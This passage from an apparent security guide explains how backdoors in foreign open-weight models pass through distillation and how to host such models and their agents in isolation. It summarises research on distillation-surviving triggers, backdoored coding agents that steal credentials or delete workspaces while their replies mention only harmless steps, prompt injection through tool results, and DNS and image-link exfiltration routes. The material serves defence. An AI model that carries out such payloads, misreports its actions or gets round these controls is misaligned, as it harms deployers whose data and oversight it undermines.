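5. Train the student on the rest, then test it on private questions and on inputs with likely triggers.

Public benchmarks are a poor test of the student because a teacher trained on the test questions can raise the student's score. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher on questions from GPQA, a hard science test, and distilled it using unrelated prompts. A Gemma student's GPQA score still rose from 29.3% to 35.9%.

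Step 5 has two versions. In text distillation, the student trains on the teacher's answers as if they were ordinary fine-tuning examples. In logit distillation, it also learns to match the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next tokens. The extra loss at each position is

KL = Σ p_teacher(token) × log [p_teacher(token) / p_student(token)]

which is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, and "yes" comes out. The text contains only "yes", while logit distillation passes on both numbers. This usually makes a better student, but it also gives a backdoor more ways across.

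### Why most backdoors stay behind

When the trigger is absent, a backdoored teacher answers much as a clean one would, so its answers contain little information about the backdoor. The trigger's absence helps a backdoor survive fine-tuning, but in distillation it makes the student less likely to learn the backdoor.

*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero et al., 2025) tested whether backdoors survive distillation, using six Llama 2 models with known backdoors that made them answer harmful requests. Each was distilled into a clean 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model using logits and Alpaca, a public set of prompts. With the trigger present, the teachers complied with 10% to 93% of 300 harmful requests and the students with less than 6%. For the strongest backdoor, compliance fell from 93.3% in the teacher to 2.0% in the student. This result is the most informative because the other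 five teachers had weak backdoors to begin with, complying with 37% of requests or less.

*Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) found the same with much stronger backdoors in Qwen, Llama and Gemma teachers. The meaningless string "tq" triggered a fixed refusal. When no training prompt contained "tq", the students refused no more often on it than on similar strings.

### Triggers built to survive

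De Muri and colleagues then designed a backdoor for an attacker who expects distillation. The trigger is three words that are each common but rarely appear together. Each word alone slightly raises the teacher's probability of the payload. The teacher's text looks normal, but a student trained on the teacher's probabilities copies the small increases, which add up when all three words appear.

In one test, the payload was answering in French. The teacher was a Llama 2 model, and the student was a model from a different company, Mistral. The student answered in French 68.6% of the time with the trigger and 3.3% without it. When the payload was compliance with harmful requests, the Mistral student complied with about 21% of them whether or not the trigger was present, so distillation had damaged its refusals but had not passed on a working backdoor.

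The attacker doesn't need to know the deployer's exact prompts. When the trigger words came from Alpaca alone, attack success for harmful requests was 7.8% on students distilled with a different prompt set, ShareGPT. Choosing words from three public sets, including ShareGPT, raised it to 59.9%. Unpublished in-house prompts are harder to anticipate, but they will also contain common English words.

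Mansurov and colleagues compared text and logit distillation using this kind of trigger, with words such as "name", "difference" and "many". The teachers refused at least 99% of triggered requests. The students trained on ordinary prompts with no examples of the backdoor, and the table gives the share of triggered requests they refused:

| Teacher and student | Text distillation | Logit distillation |
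|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-1.7B | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B to Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-4B to Gemma-2B | 0.0% | 56.5% |

The untouched models refused 0% to 1.5% of the time, so text distillation passed on almost none of the refusal behavior. A deployer whose goal is safety should train on text alone, even if the student performs slightly worse.

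### Triggers that arrive with the training data

The protection depends on keeping the trigger out of the prompts, which is difficult if they come from public datasets or from the logs of a chatbot that strangers can use. Sumit and colleagues added "tq" to 150 of 3,000 prompts. When it was at the end of the request, students refused 95% to 97% of triggered requests. When it was at a random position, the Qwen student refused 16%, the Llama student 47% and the Gemma student 79%. Sixty triggered prompts were too few to pass the backdoor on to the Qwen student.

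Such a backdoor can also respond to strings other than its trigger, which makes it easier to find. The Qwen student that had learned the trigger at the end of requests also refused 44% of requests ending in other two-letter strings. But a tester can easily miss the backdoor by putting the trigger in the wrong position. Gemma students trained in this way refused 85% to 88% of requests with "tq" at the end and only 10% to 14% with it in the middle. The researchers recommend running teacher and student on the same inputs, with the suspected trigger in several positions and with similar strings for comparison.

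Distilling an agent carries a further risk because the student trains on recordings of the teacher's work, which include the web pages and tool results the teacher read. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in some of those pages. The teacher followed them, and its recordings taught the student to send out private data whenever a trigger appeared. About 200 poisoned recordings in 4,000 were enough for customer service agents, and 1,242 in about 54,000 for web agents. The attack works even with a trustworthy teacher, so the teacher should gather its recordings on closed copies of websites rather than on the live internet.

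### Bad habits that need no trigger

If a teacher regularly writes insecure code, the student learns to do the same from the teacher's answers. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, planted biases in teacher models, such as inserting advertisements, phishing links or insecure code. With 25 poisoned examples, 0.25% of the teacher's training set, a teacher showed the planted bias in 69.4% of its answers on the targeted task, and its student did so in 76.9%. Both text and logit distillation passed the bias on, and automatic filters, including language models that graded the answers, did not reliably catch it.

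A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 would therefore probably copy much of its tendency to write vulnerable code. The deployer has to remove the flaws from R1's code before training on it, using the same checks as for any other code R1 writes.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student model can pick up a trait from its teacher through data unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A student trained on those numbers became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. This worked when the teacher and student came from the same starting model, but not when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was Qwen.

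*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains why it would matter that the teacher and student share a starting point. A preference shifts the teacher's number choices in ways that depend on the teacher's internal structure. A student with the same structure can recover the preference from those shifts, but for a student with a different structure they are noise.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Owls* that a backdoor can pass to a student in this way. They trained a Qwen teacher with 9 billion parameters to answer in French when a prompt gave a female name, then had it produce about 90,000 number sequences. Students from the same starting model, trained on the teacher's probabilities, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0% of those with male names. The teachers' rate was 95.5%. The researchers had kept only the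 half of the sequences most characteristic of the teacher, which a deployer would have no reason to do. Text distillation also passed on the backdoor, but it took 4.5 million sequences and the rate peaked at 17%.

Starting from a different model may not block the effect as reliably as the 2025 result suggested. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of animal preferences in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, an American model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find some transfer between different models. When a small model called Pythia learned from a copy of itself, 97% of training runs beat every comparison run, and those runs typically raised the animal's probability by 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, 14% of runs did so, with a typical gain of 2.5 points. When training used logits,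 preferences transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Most of these models were far smaller than the ones companies use.

Avoiding LoRA, which trains small add-on weights, doesn't rule out subliminal learning either. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, but Tang and colleagues also produced it by retraining all of a model's weights.

Ordinary text can transfer preferences from one company's model to another's more strongly than numbers can. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told Google's Gemma-3 to favour a person or institution and give short answers to everyday questions, then removed every detectable reference to the favourite. On a test that asked for favourites, a Qwen student trained on the answers scored 96% for Ronald Reagan and 12% for Catholicism, while students trained on clean answers scored 0%. Rewriting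 every answer with another model did not reliably stop the transfer, and neither did filtering the answers with a model told exactly how the attack worked. The researchers also used the method to plant preferences that only a passphrase activated.

In the main tests, a teacher given the hidden instruction wrote all the training answers, and the effect weakened as clean answers were mixed in. To get the same effect, a foreign developer would need a model that leans the same way in nearly everything it writes. This is a realistic worry for political slant, but much less so for a rare trigger that makes the model upload a password file.

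### Two students of one teacher

Suppose an American insurer wants a model to answer staff questions about its policies. It chooses Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B as the teacher and writes 40,000 prompts. It has two candidate students, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from a small Qwen model.

| Route for a backdoor | Gemma student | Small Qwen student |
|---|---|---|
| Already in the student's starting weights | Not from Alibaba | Possible, if Alibaba put it in the whole family |
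| Rare trigger, absent from the prompts | Very unlikely to pass | Very unlikely to pass |
| Trigger of common words, text only | Unlikely to pass | 0% to 3% in tests |
| Trigger of common words, with logits | Can pass, as from Llama to Mistral | 19% to 69% in tests |
| Subliminal transfer | Weak or absent in most tests | Possible |
| Insecure code and slanted answers | Passes | Passes |

The first row matters most because, if Alibaba had planted a backdoor in all its models, the small Qwen student would have it before training began. Training on the teacher's answers would then be ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, which did not remove well-prepared backdoors.

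Suppose each of the three words in the common-word trigger appears independently in 2% of the insurer's prompts. About 2,350 of the 40,000 prompts would then contain at least one of the words, giving logit distillation plenty of examples to copy from. The expected number containing all three is only about 0.3 (40,000 × 0.02³), so the payload would probably never appear in the answers for the insurer to notice.

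The Gemma student has another, accidental advantage. Gemma and Qwen split text into different tokens, which makes their probabilities hard to match, so the insurer would normally train on text alone. Dubiński and colleagues' results also support choosing Gemma. A Qwen student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8% after it trained on unrelated text from a Qwen teacher that had been trained to count letters. NVIDIA's Nemotron, trained on a Qwen teacher's answers, stayed at about 9%.

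The insurer should choose Gemma. A student from the teacher's own family is cheaper to run, but it gives little protection against the developer.

### Costs

The main drawback of distillation is lost capability. In Sumit and colleagues' experiments, the teachers answered 55% to 64% of general knowledge questions correctly and the students 37% to 46%. Guessing would give 25%. Much of the drop reflects size, since the students had 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and the teachers 3 to 4 billion. A larger student should lose less, but an organization that wants a Chinese model because it performs better than every trusted alternative will lose part of that advantage.

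All the training and testing in that study took about 300 hours on single GPUs. At company scale, running the teacher costs much more. The weights of a 397-billion-parameter model take up 794 gigabytes at 16 bits, so holding them requires at least ten GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The organization has to pay for that machine and isolate it, even though the teacher will never serve a user.

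Licences can differ within one model family. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-0.5B under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence but Qwen2.5-3B under a research licence. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models have their own terms. A company therefore has to check the exact teacher's licence for limits on commercial use and on training other models with its outputs, and check the student's licence too. Distillation also may not change the model's legal status, since the US order for civilian agencies could cover an American model trained on DeepSeek's answers.

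### Who distils, and what outsiders can check

Several large developers use distillation, mainly to improve small models. Mansurov and colleagues cite DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into smaller Qwen and Llama models, as well as Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3. NVIDIA also uses distillation, with training text written by Qwen.

Like the insurer's Gemma student, DeepSeek's Llama-based models have a Chinese teacher and an American base, but they offer no protection against DeepSeek because DeepSeek ran the training. Distillation works as a safeguard only if the deployer, or someone it trusts, chooses the prompts and trains the student.

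An outsider can partly check a distiller's account by downloading the student's weights and comparing them with those of known models, as Cisco did with Nemotron. But the outsider can't tell from the weights which prompts the distiller used, whether it trained on text or logits, or what it filtered out. An auditor would need the prompts, the teacher's saved answers, the starting weights and the training scripts, and could then search the answers and train a second student for comparison. An organization that distils in-house can keep all of these records, though it can't get the equivalent ones for the foreign model.

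## Hosting the model in isolation and restricting its network access

Even an organization that only distils a foreign model has to run the original. Whether a backdoor could send the organization's data out depends largely on where the model runs and what that machine can connect to. Isolation helps prevent this even if nobody knows what triggers the backdoor, but it doesn't protect against insecure code that a programmer copies from the model's answers.

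### Why weights cannot open a connection

The weights affect only which token comes next. Only a running program can open a network connection, through a request to the operating system. If the model writes a command to upload a file, the file is not uploaded unless another program runs that command. A flaw in the inference server could in theory let unusual output run code, which is another reason to keep the server patched.

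Running DeepSeek's weights on one's own server sends nothing anywhere, according to *Running Chinese Open-Weight AI Models Privately in a UK Organisation* (Thomas, 2026). That is true of the weights, but a local model's tools can still reach the internet (Bartlett, 2026, *Your local model can't reach the internet. Its tools can*). The Qwen model that tried to reach Beijing in Cohere's test would have made the upload through a tool. Many companies have nonetheless concluded that their data can't leave their own systems if they run the weights themselves, an idea that Cohere calls comforting.

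Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that other companies have since reproduced Cohere's result. Zenity Labs, a security firm, found that requests to an Alibaba server in Singapore began with the Qwen3.8 family, and could not find a trigger for them. Vals AI, which evaluates models, found a high rate of hallucination in the Singapore requests. Each company thought an accident was more likely than a backdoor, but none ruled out a backdoor.

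Cohere's findings seem to support the view that a model without an internet connection keeps data safe, because the test environment had no connection and the upload failed. Colville takes them as a challenge to that view, but they instead undermine the belief that self-hosting is enough when the machine has ordinary network access.

### Four places to run the model

The strictest option is to run the model on a computer with no network connection. Staff bring documents on a drive and read the answers on the screen, so even if the model or its loading code is malicious, data can leave only if a person carries it out. Classified government networks apply the same principle on a larger scale by connecting many machines to each other but not to the internet.

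The hardware can be modest. Thomas reports that Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters run at 4 bits on a single consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and that a suitable workstation costs a few thousand pounds. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, generates 18.5 tokens per second on one RTX 4090 card, which is fast enough for one person or a small team. The larger drawback is inconvenience, because someone has to carry every document, software update and security patch to the isolated machine. This arrangement therefore suits an analyst who regularly handles sensitive files better than a whole department.

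An organization can host the model for all its staff on an internal server with no outbound route, so they can reach it over the office network but it can't open connections to the outside. A large model with 671 billion parameters needs about 413 gigabytes of memory at 4-bit precision, including working memory, and the usual minimum is a server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs.

Thomas prices such a server at about $11,680 a month, assuming a rental rate of $2 per GPU per hour and no staff costs. The same money would buy almost 42 billion output tokens of V4-Flash from DeepSeek's own service. To match that, the server would have to generate about 16,000 tokens a second continuously. Thomas concludes that organizations host models themselves because confidentiality, regulation or contracts prevent them from sending data to anyone, and almost never to save money. But an organization that distrusts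 DeepSeek wouldn't use its service at any price, so it would be a little fairer to compare self-hosting with using a Western company that hosts the same weights, which may charge more.

A deployer that rents machines in a private cloud network doesn't have to buy the hardware. It puts the inference machine in a section of the cloud with no public address and sends all outbound traffic through a gateway that permits only a short list of destinations. CAISI, for instance, used its own cloud servers to test GLM-5.2. The deployer can add GPUs for a busy month and return them afterwards, but it has to trust the cloud company and maintain the list.

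Data could leave through any address on that list. If the list includes the general address of a cloud storage service because the organization keeps its weights there, a triggered agent could upload files to an account that a stranger has opened on the same service. The list should allow only the organization's own storage space and block the rest of the service. This matters in practice, since the Qwen model's destination in Cohere's test was a storage server at a large commercial cloud.

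The least strict option is a managed service, in which a domestic cloud provider runs the model and customers pay for what they use. Airbnb, for example, runs Chinese models only through approved American providers. The law firm Cooley explains in *Unlocking the Weights* that self-hosting makes the deployer responsible for access controls, maintenance, monitoring and breach notification. A managed provider may take on part of that work and offer contractual protections, but it is also one more vendor that handles the data.

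A managed service makes some of the earlier checks impossible. The customer usually can't hash the weights or read the chat template, and has to ask the provider which version it runs and how it handles updates. A domestic service should be run by a domestic company as well as hosted in domestic data centres. Alibaba Cloud has data centres in the United States, but a request to one of them still goes to a company that Chinese law can compel.

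A small firm without security staff is probably safer with a well-run managed service than with a badly configured server of its own. A firm that can run an internal server properly should prefer to do so if its data is sensitive enough to justify the cost.

### What Microsoft does on Azure

Microsoft added DeepSeek's R1 to its Azure AI Foundry catalogue soon after the model's release. Microsoft said the catalogue held more than 1,800 models at the time. In a post on securing models in Foundry, Microsoft describes two protections, isolation and scanning.

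Isolation controls where data goes. Microsoft hosts the models on its own servers, and they have no connection to their developers while running, so DeepSeek receives no data from customers who use R1 on Azure. Microsoft also does not use customers' data to train shared models. Each model runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others but can't normally reach them. Microsoft treats the model like any other software a customer might run there, and assumes some of that software is hostile.

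The scans apply to the catalogue's highest-visibility models before release. There are four:

- a malware analysis, which looks for malicious code in the model's files;
- a vulnerability assessment, which looks for known and new security flaws that affect AI models;
- a backdoor scan, which looks for signs such as the ability to run arbitrary code or make network calls;
- an integrity check, which examines the model's layers and weights for tampering or corruption.

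The model's page shows whether Microsoft has scanned the model. For R1, experts also examined the source code and attacked the system as an adversary would. When Microsoft described these extra checks, the page did not yet show them.

The backdoor scan is easy to misread because code execution and network calls are signs of harmful software in or around the model, whereas a backdoor in the weights could be just a tendency to write bad code after a certain phrase. Microsoft makes the same distinction in its 2026 post on backdoor detection, describing malware scanning as a first line of defence against malicious files and hidden behaviour trained into the weights as a subtler challenge.

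Microsoft also acknowledges that no scan can detect every malicious action. It advises customers to judge a model mainly by how far they trust its developer, which is little help to someone who chose Azure because they don't trust DeepSeek. Isolation is more useful to that customer than scanning because it completely removes the developer's access to prompts and answers. However, it mainly protects Azure and its other customers from the model, and the customer using the model still has to handle its output.

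### Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2

In July 2026 an autonomous system of AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff wanted language models to help them analyze the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models over the internet, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker.

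Staff then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own infrastructure. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They finished in hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran locally, neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in the log left the company.

This is a good argument for having a self-hosted model, but weak evidence that GLM-5.2 is safe. The model did one short job, and Hugging Face was replacing the affected credentials anyway, which limited the harm a leak could have done. The job also called for more caution because the log was text generated by an attacker's software, and anyone who knew a trigger could have put it there. Running a model on a machine with no outbound route matters most when the model reads hostile material.

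Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident. That means checking the files and building the isolated server in advance, because few people would do either carefully during an attack.

### Building an isolated server

The procedure below is for an internal server, but most of it also applies to a private cloud network. It is based on advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which, according to Thomas, tells organizations to treat weights from outside as untrusted code. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) points to fuller advice from the security agencies of five countries on running AI systems that someone else developed.

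1. Load the weights from an offline registry. The server should copy the approved files from the internal registry and never from the internet. Hugging Face's software normally contacts the platform when it loads a model by name, even if there is already a copy on the disk, and the setting `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` stops this. The registry also protects against a cut in supply, because, as Thomas notes, nobody can recall weights that an organization has already downloaded.

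2. Give inference its own machine. It should hold no passwords, no shared folders and no other applications. The application that stores documents and user accounts runs elsewhere and sends the model only the text it needs for each request. In the Hugging Face attack, the intruder first gained control of one machine that processed data, took cloud and cluster credentials from there, and used them to get into several other clusters. On a rented machine, the deployer should also block the cloud's internal service that supplies credentials to programs.

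3. Refuse outbound traffic by default. The firewall should permit replies to the application and new entries to the log server, and refuse everything else, including connections to other internal systems. The rule should sit on network equipment outside the machine, because a program that gains administrator rights on the machine could switch off the machine's own firewall. It has to cover both versions of the internet protocol, IPv4 and IPv6.

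4. Control name resolution. Before a program connects to a named address, it asks a name server for the numeric one. An ordinary name server passes unfamiliar names on to a server that the name's owner runs, so the lookup itself can carry data to an outsider while the firewall refuses every direct connection. A name can have up to 253 characters, which is plenty for a password. The inference machine needs the names of only two or three internal machines. The deployer can list these in a local file and refuse all other lookups.

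5. Switch off telemetry, the usage reports that software sends to its makers. The inference server vLLM sends anonymous usage statistics by default, and the setting `VLLM_NO_USAGE_STATS=1` turns them off. Chat interfaces, monitoring programs and update checkers often send reports too. The firewall would refuse these anyway, but they would fill the log with harmless refusals and make a suspicious one harder to notice.

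6. Keep the logs out of the model's reach. The inference machine sends each prompt, answer and tool request to a separate log server, which accepts new entries but doesn't let that machine read, change or delete old ones. The firewall sends its refusals there too. These logs will contain most of the sensitive text the model has read, so they need the same protection as the original documents.

7. Test the block. From the inference machine, under the account that runs the model, a tester tries to reach an outside server that the organization controls. The tester tries it by name and by number, over IPv4 and IPv6, and also looks up a unique made-up name to see whether the request arrives at the organization's own public name server. The same attempts from an ordinary office computer should succeed. Otherwise silence at the other end might only mean that the test server was down.

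Blocking all network requests except those to a short list of permitted addresses works better than blocking known Chinese addresses. The reported requests went to both Beijing and Singapore, and Qwen sometimes invents addresses, so no list of bad destinations would be complete. With a list of permitted addresses, the deployer also doesn't have to decide whether a request was espionage or an accident of training. Bartlett likewise concludes that a deployer can fix the problem without knowing its cause.

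Trying a forbidden connection directly takes minutes and tests the block better than watching the model does. If a model attempts an outside connection once in 100,000 actions, the upper end of Cohere's estimate, a tester who watches 1,000 actions has about a 1% chance of seeing an attempt. Bartlett had two fixes that looked fine but did nothing, which suggests that a deployer who checks only the settings could easily be misled. The test is worth repeating after every change to the network, the server software or the machine.

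Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that network restrictions around AI systems have failed in 2026, including at leading American developers. A deployer should therefore decide what to put on the machine as if its network restrictions might fail.

### The paths that remain

Even when blocking network access works, the model can still leak data in its normal output. If strangers can use the model, as with a customer service chatbot, someone who knows the backdoor trigger could type it in and receive the system prompt, or another customer's details if the application has given them to the model. A firewall can't stop this because it can't tell a leaked record from a helpful reply. The application has to ensure that the model receives only data that the person asking is entitled to see. This also applies inside a company. Thomas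 warns that a local model connected to document stores inherits every weakness in their access controls, so an employee could obtain a confidential file through the model without any backdoor.

Chat interfaces can also leak data when they turn web addresses in an answer into links and pictures. If an answer contains the address of a picture on an outside server, the user's browser fetches the picture immediately and sends that server the whole address, including any text the model has put in it. The request bypasses the inference machine's firewall because it comes from the user's laptop, which has ordinary internet access. The simplest remedy is to display answers as plain text. An interface that needs links can show them without loading anything, and load pictures only from the organization's own servers. Links still carry some risk because users may click them, but they are less dangerous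 than pictures that load automatically.

Tools give the model its widest path to the outside network, because they let it do things it can't do alone. A web search sends the query to a search company, and a command line can send almost anything if the machine it runs on has an outside connection. Isolating the inference machine is not enough if the agent's tools run somewhere else. The machine where the commands run, often a programmer's laptop, must also refuse outbound connections by default.

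Other software on the machine can also send data out in normal use, even if the model has no control over it. Backup programs copy files to remote storage, and monitoring programs report to a supplier's website. If a backup program copies the inference server's temporary files to a service abroad, it also sends the prompts they contain. The deployer should remove such programs from the inference machine or point them at internal servers.

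### What a limit on outbound volume can stop

Some machines need an outbound connection, and their owners sometimes limit how much data they can send. Suppose a company lets the machine that runs its agent's tools send at most 10 megabytes a day. The agent can read a 50-gigabyte customer database, and the machine also holds a 40-character key to the company's cloud account.

| What a thief wants | Size | Time under the limit |
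|---|---|---|
| The whole database | 50 GB | 5,000 days, or almost 14 years |
| Names and card numbers of 100,000 customers, at 100 bytes each | 10 MB | 1 day |
| The key | 40 bytes | 0.0004% of one day's allowance |

Even compressed to a fifth of its size, the database would take almost three years of daily transfers to copy out, long enough for someone to notice. The limit does little to protect the customers' card numbers and doesn't protect the key at all. A limit low enough to stop the key would stop all traffic, because even an empty packet on an ordinary internet connection takes 40 bytes.

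Generation speed limits a model that can only write text to about the same volume. Thomas gives a speed of 29.1 tokens per second for Kimi K2.6 on four consumer graphics cards. At roughly four characters per token, that is 10 megabytes a day, so copying out the whole database would again take over 13 years. A large server that answers hundreds of users at once could do it in weeks. A volume limit is worth having if the model has a file-transfer tool, because one short command could then send the entire database.

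Measuring traffic against the limit also helps detect unusual activity. If the machine normally sends two megabytes a day, a day when it sends nine megabytes is worth investigating, even though that is under the limit. But sending the key would add too little traffic to stand out from normal variation.

The company has to keep small secrets, such as access keys, out of the model's reach. It can store a key on a separate server that adds it to approved requests after the agent has written them, so the agent never sees the key. Where that isn't practical, the company can issue keys that expire after 15 minutes and work only from its own network addresses. A thief outside the network couldn't use such a key, but the agent could still misuse it from inside.

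## Limiting what an agent built on the model may do

An agent can do damage without sending anything out, so keeping access keys away from the model is not enough. A program called a harness, such as OpenAI's Codex CLI or Anthropic's Claude Code, gives the model a list of tools along with the user's request. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short structured text giving the tool's name and settings. The harness carries out the call, often with all the permissions of the person who started the harness, and adds the result to the conversation so the model can choose its next step.

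A person can ignore a chat answer produced by a backdoor trigger, but an agent's harness, the software that runs its tool calls, immediately carries out any call the trigger produces. Every tool result also gives outsiders another place to put a trigger. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, reports that a backdoor can affect an agent's planning, tool use, commands and stored memory, and can be used to steal data.

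### Demonstrations in real coding tools

ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published in October 2026, gives the cheapest demonstration. An abliterated model is one whose weights someone has edited to remove its refusals, and many people download such models without checking them. When the altered copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mentioned earlier read the trigger phrase, it called Codex's command tool to fetch a script from the internet and run it. The script sent the project's credential files to an outside server. The model contained only the script's address, so whoever controls that address could change the attack months after a victim installed the model.

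The altered model produced the harmful command on all 50 triggered requests and the correct tool call on all 50 clean ones. Training took about two and a half hours and cost about $8. With 50 trials, the true success rate could be as low as 94%.

ProjectDiscovery put the trigger in the user's own message, where an outsider can rarely write. The company counted how often the model wrote the command, and it showed the theft itself in a recorded run. The command needed network access to send the credentials out, and Codex's default sandbox switches that access off, according to Vaughan (2026), who blogs about the tool. The result is therefore good evidence about agents with network access but weak evidence about agents without it.

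In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested triggers that come from files. They planted backdoors in two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The agent received an ordinary task in one of five public code projects, where it would come across a nonsense keyword in a file or file name. The payload deleted the workspace, leaked every command the user later typed, or opened the machine to remote control. In the strongest versions, the attack succeeded in 84% to 95% of trials, and the payload almost never appeared without the trigger.

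The backdoor also worked in harnesses the training data did not cover. The researchers prepared the data with Claude Code, where the two models carried out one of the payloads in 97% and 91% of trials. The rates were 74% and 77% in Pi, an open-source harness, and 37% and 63% in Codex. Changing the harness therefore reduces the risk somewhat but doesn't remove it.

In another version, the backdoor worked only if Claude Code offered the model one particular tool. The larger model carried out the payload 95% of the time with the tool present and never without it. A deployer who tests a model in a simplified setup could miss such a backdoor, so the test should use the same harness and tools as the real system.

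After a short round of reinforcement learning, the smaller altered model scored 35.6% on a test of terminal tasks, compared with 31.0% for the original, so a victim would have a reason to prefer it. The larger altered model still scored below the original, largely because it ran out of time more often.

Syros and colleagues excluded sessions in which a person intervenes, and they ran the attacks to measure the backdoor, not to compare defences. The attack relied on the models mentioning the trigger in their written reasoning. Without that, its success rate in unfamiliar projects fell to 1% or less. A deployer who reads the reasoning might catch such a backdoor, but the researchers cite other 2026 work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked harmless.

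### Tools, secrets and credentials

The deployer should first list every tool the agent has, what it can read and change, and where it can send data, then remove whatever the job doesn't need. A command line deserves the most attention because it can do the work of most other tools. Many harnesses start helper programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside software. These helpers run like any other program on the computer, so they belong on the list too.

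A person has to choose which tools the agent can use. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) describes a defence called Tool Filter, which has the model list the fewest tools it needs before it starts. This can help when a trustworthy model might later read a malicious web page, but a backdoored model could list the tool that its payload uses.

The next step is to remove secrets from the workspace, the folder the agent works in. ProjectDiscovery's payload looked for `.env` files, as did the one that Zhan and colleagues put in their coding agents. The agent should get a fresh copy of the project with made-up passwords, on a machine without the programmer's keys, cloud logins or command history. The copy should also leave out the project's version history, which may still contain deleted passwords.

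Some jobs require giving the agent a real credential. The short-lived keys described earlier limit how long a thief can use them, but a triggered agent can act within seconds, so narrow permissions matter more here. A token for a coding agent might let it read one repository and create a branch there, but not merge changes, publish releases or open other repositories.

### The sandbox and the permitted commands

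A sandbox limits which files and networks a program can access. By default, Codex's sandbox lets commands change files in the project folder and gives them no network access. The operating system enforces a sandbox's limits, so they apply no matter what the model writes.

Lists of forbidden commands are a weak safeguard, because the same action can be written in many ways. Vaughan cites research called GuardFall, in which such lists failed in 10 of 11 coding agents. It is safer to let the agent run only a few listed commands and reach only listed network destinations, such as an internal server that supplies approved software packages.

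Even a permitted command can do something unexpected. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes Mozilla researchers' attack on agents such as Claude Code. The agent followed a project's setup instructions to use a package that was designed to fail and then recommend a repair command. That command fetched hidden instructions through a name lookup and ran them, which gave the attacker control of the machine with the developer's permissions. The project contained no malicious code for the agent or a scanner to find.

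Letting an agent run a project's tests or setup commands is close to letting it run any program, since it can edit the files that those commands execute. The list of commands is still useful for stopping crude payloads and recording the attempt, but the sandbox has to contain the payloads that get past it.

The sandbox should also make files such as the harness's settings, the project's instruction files and the scripts that run automatically when someone saves or builds the project read-only. A triggered agent could otherwise leave a command in one of these files for a program outside the sandbox to run later. The payload that leaked the user's commands worked this way, by changing a file that the command shell reads at startup. Replacing the model would not have undone that change, but a sandbox that allowed changes only inside the project folder would normally have blocked it.

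### Approval for steps that nobody can undo

A person should approve actions such as merging code, publishing software, sending messages, paying money, changing permissions and deleting data that has no backup. Requiring approval for every action is counterproductive. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and each request takes ten seconds to read, the programmer has to spend over half an hour a day reading requests and will probably stop. With four requests a day, the programmer can spend a minute on each.

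The approval screen should show the action itself, because the model's description may be false. In an example from Syros and colleagues, the agent runs the payload alongside a harmless file search, and its final reply mentions only the search. Mozilla's researchers recommend that agents show what a command will actually execute. The harness should refuse any command that downloads its instructions as it runs, because the screen can't show them in advance.

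Each approval should also apply only once, to one exact action. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) proposes making each approval a single-use credential tied to the exact bytes that will run, so an agent can't get approval for a harmless script, change it, and run the new version.

### Untrusted input, private data and outbound communication

Security specialists call the combination of untrusted input, private data and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". In TechNadu's *Codex CLI Flaw Allowed Silent Remote Code Execution Through Malicious Repository Configurations*, Andrew Bolster of the software security company Black Duck links it to a flaw discussed below. With an honest model, an attacker needs all three in one session to steal data, so removing any one prevents the theft. The input carries the attacker's instructions, the private data is the target,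 and the connection sends it out.

Removing untrusted input is not enough to secure an agent built on a backdoored model, because a date or the organization's own name can trigger the backdoor. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes triggers made up of many small cues, so a filter has no fixed phrase to find. The deployer should treat the model itself as untrusted input and keep private data and outbound communication in separate sessions, even if every document comes from its own staff.

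For example, one session, with no access to company files, could search the web for documentation and save a short note. A second session, with access to the company's code but no network connection, would read the note. The note might contain a trigger, but the second session couldn't send the code anywhere. The two sessions must not share a stored memory or a folder that both can write to, since the second session could leave secrets there for the first to send.

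### How well these defences work, and what they cost

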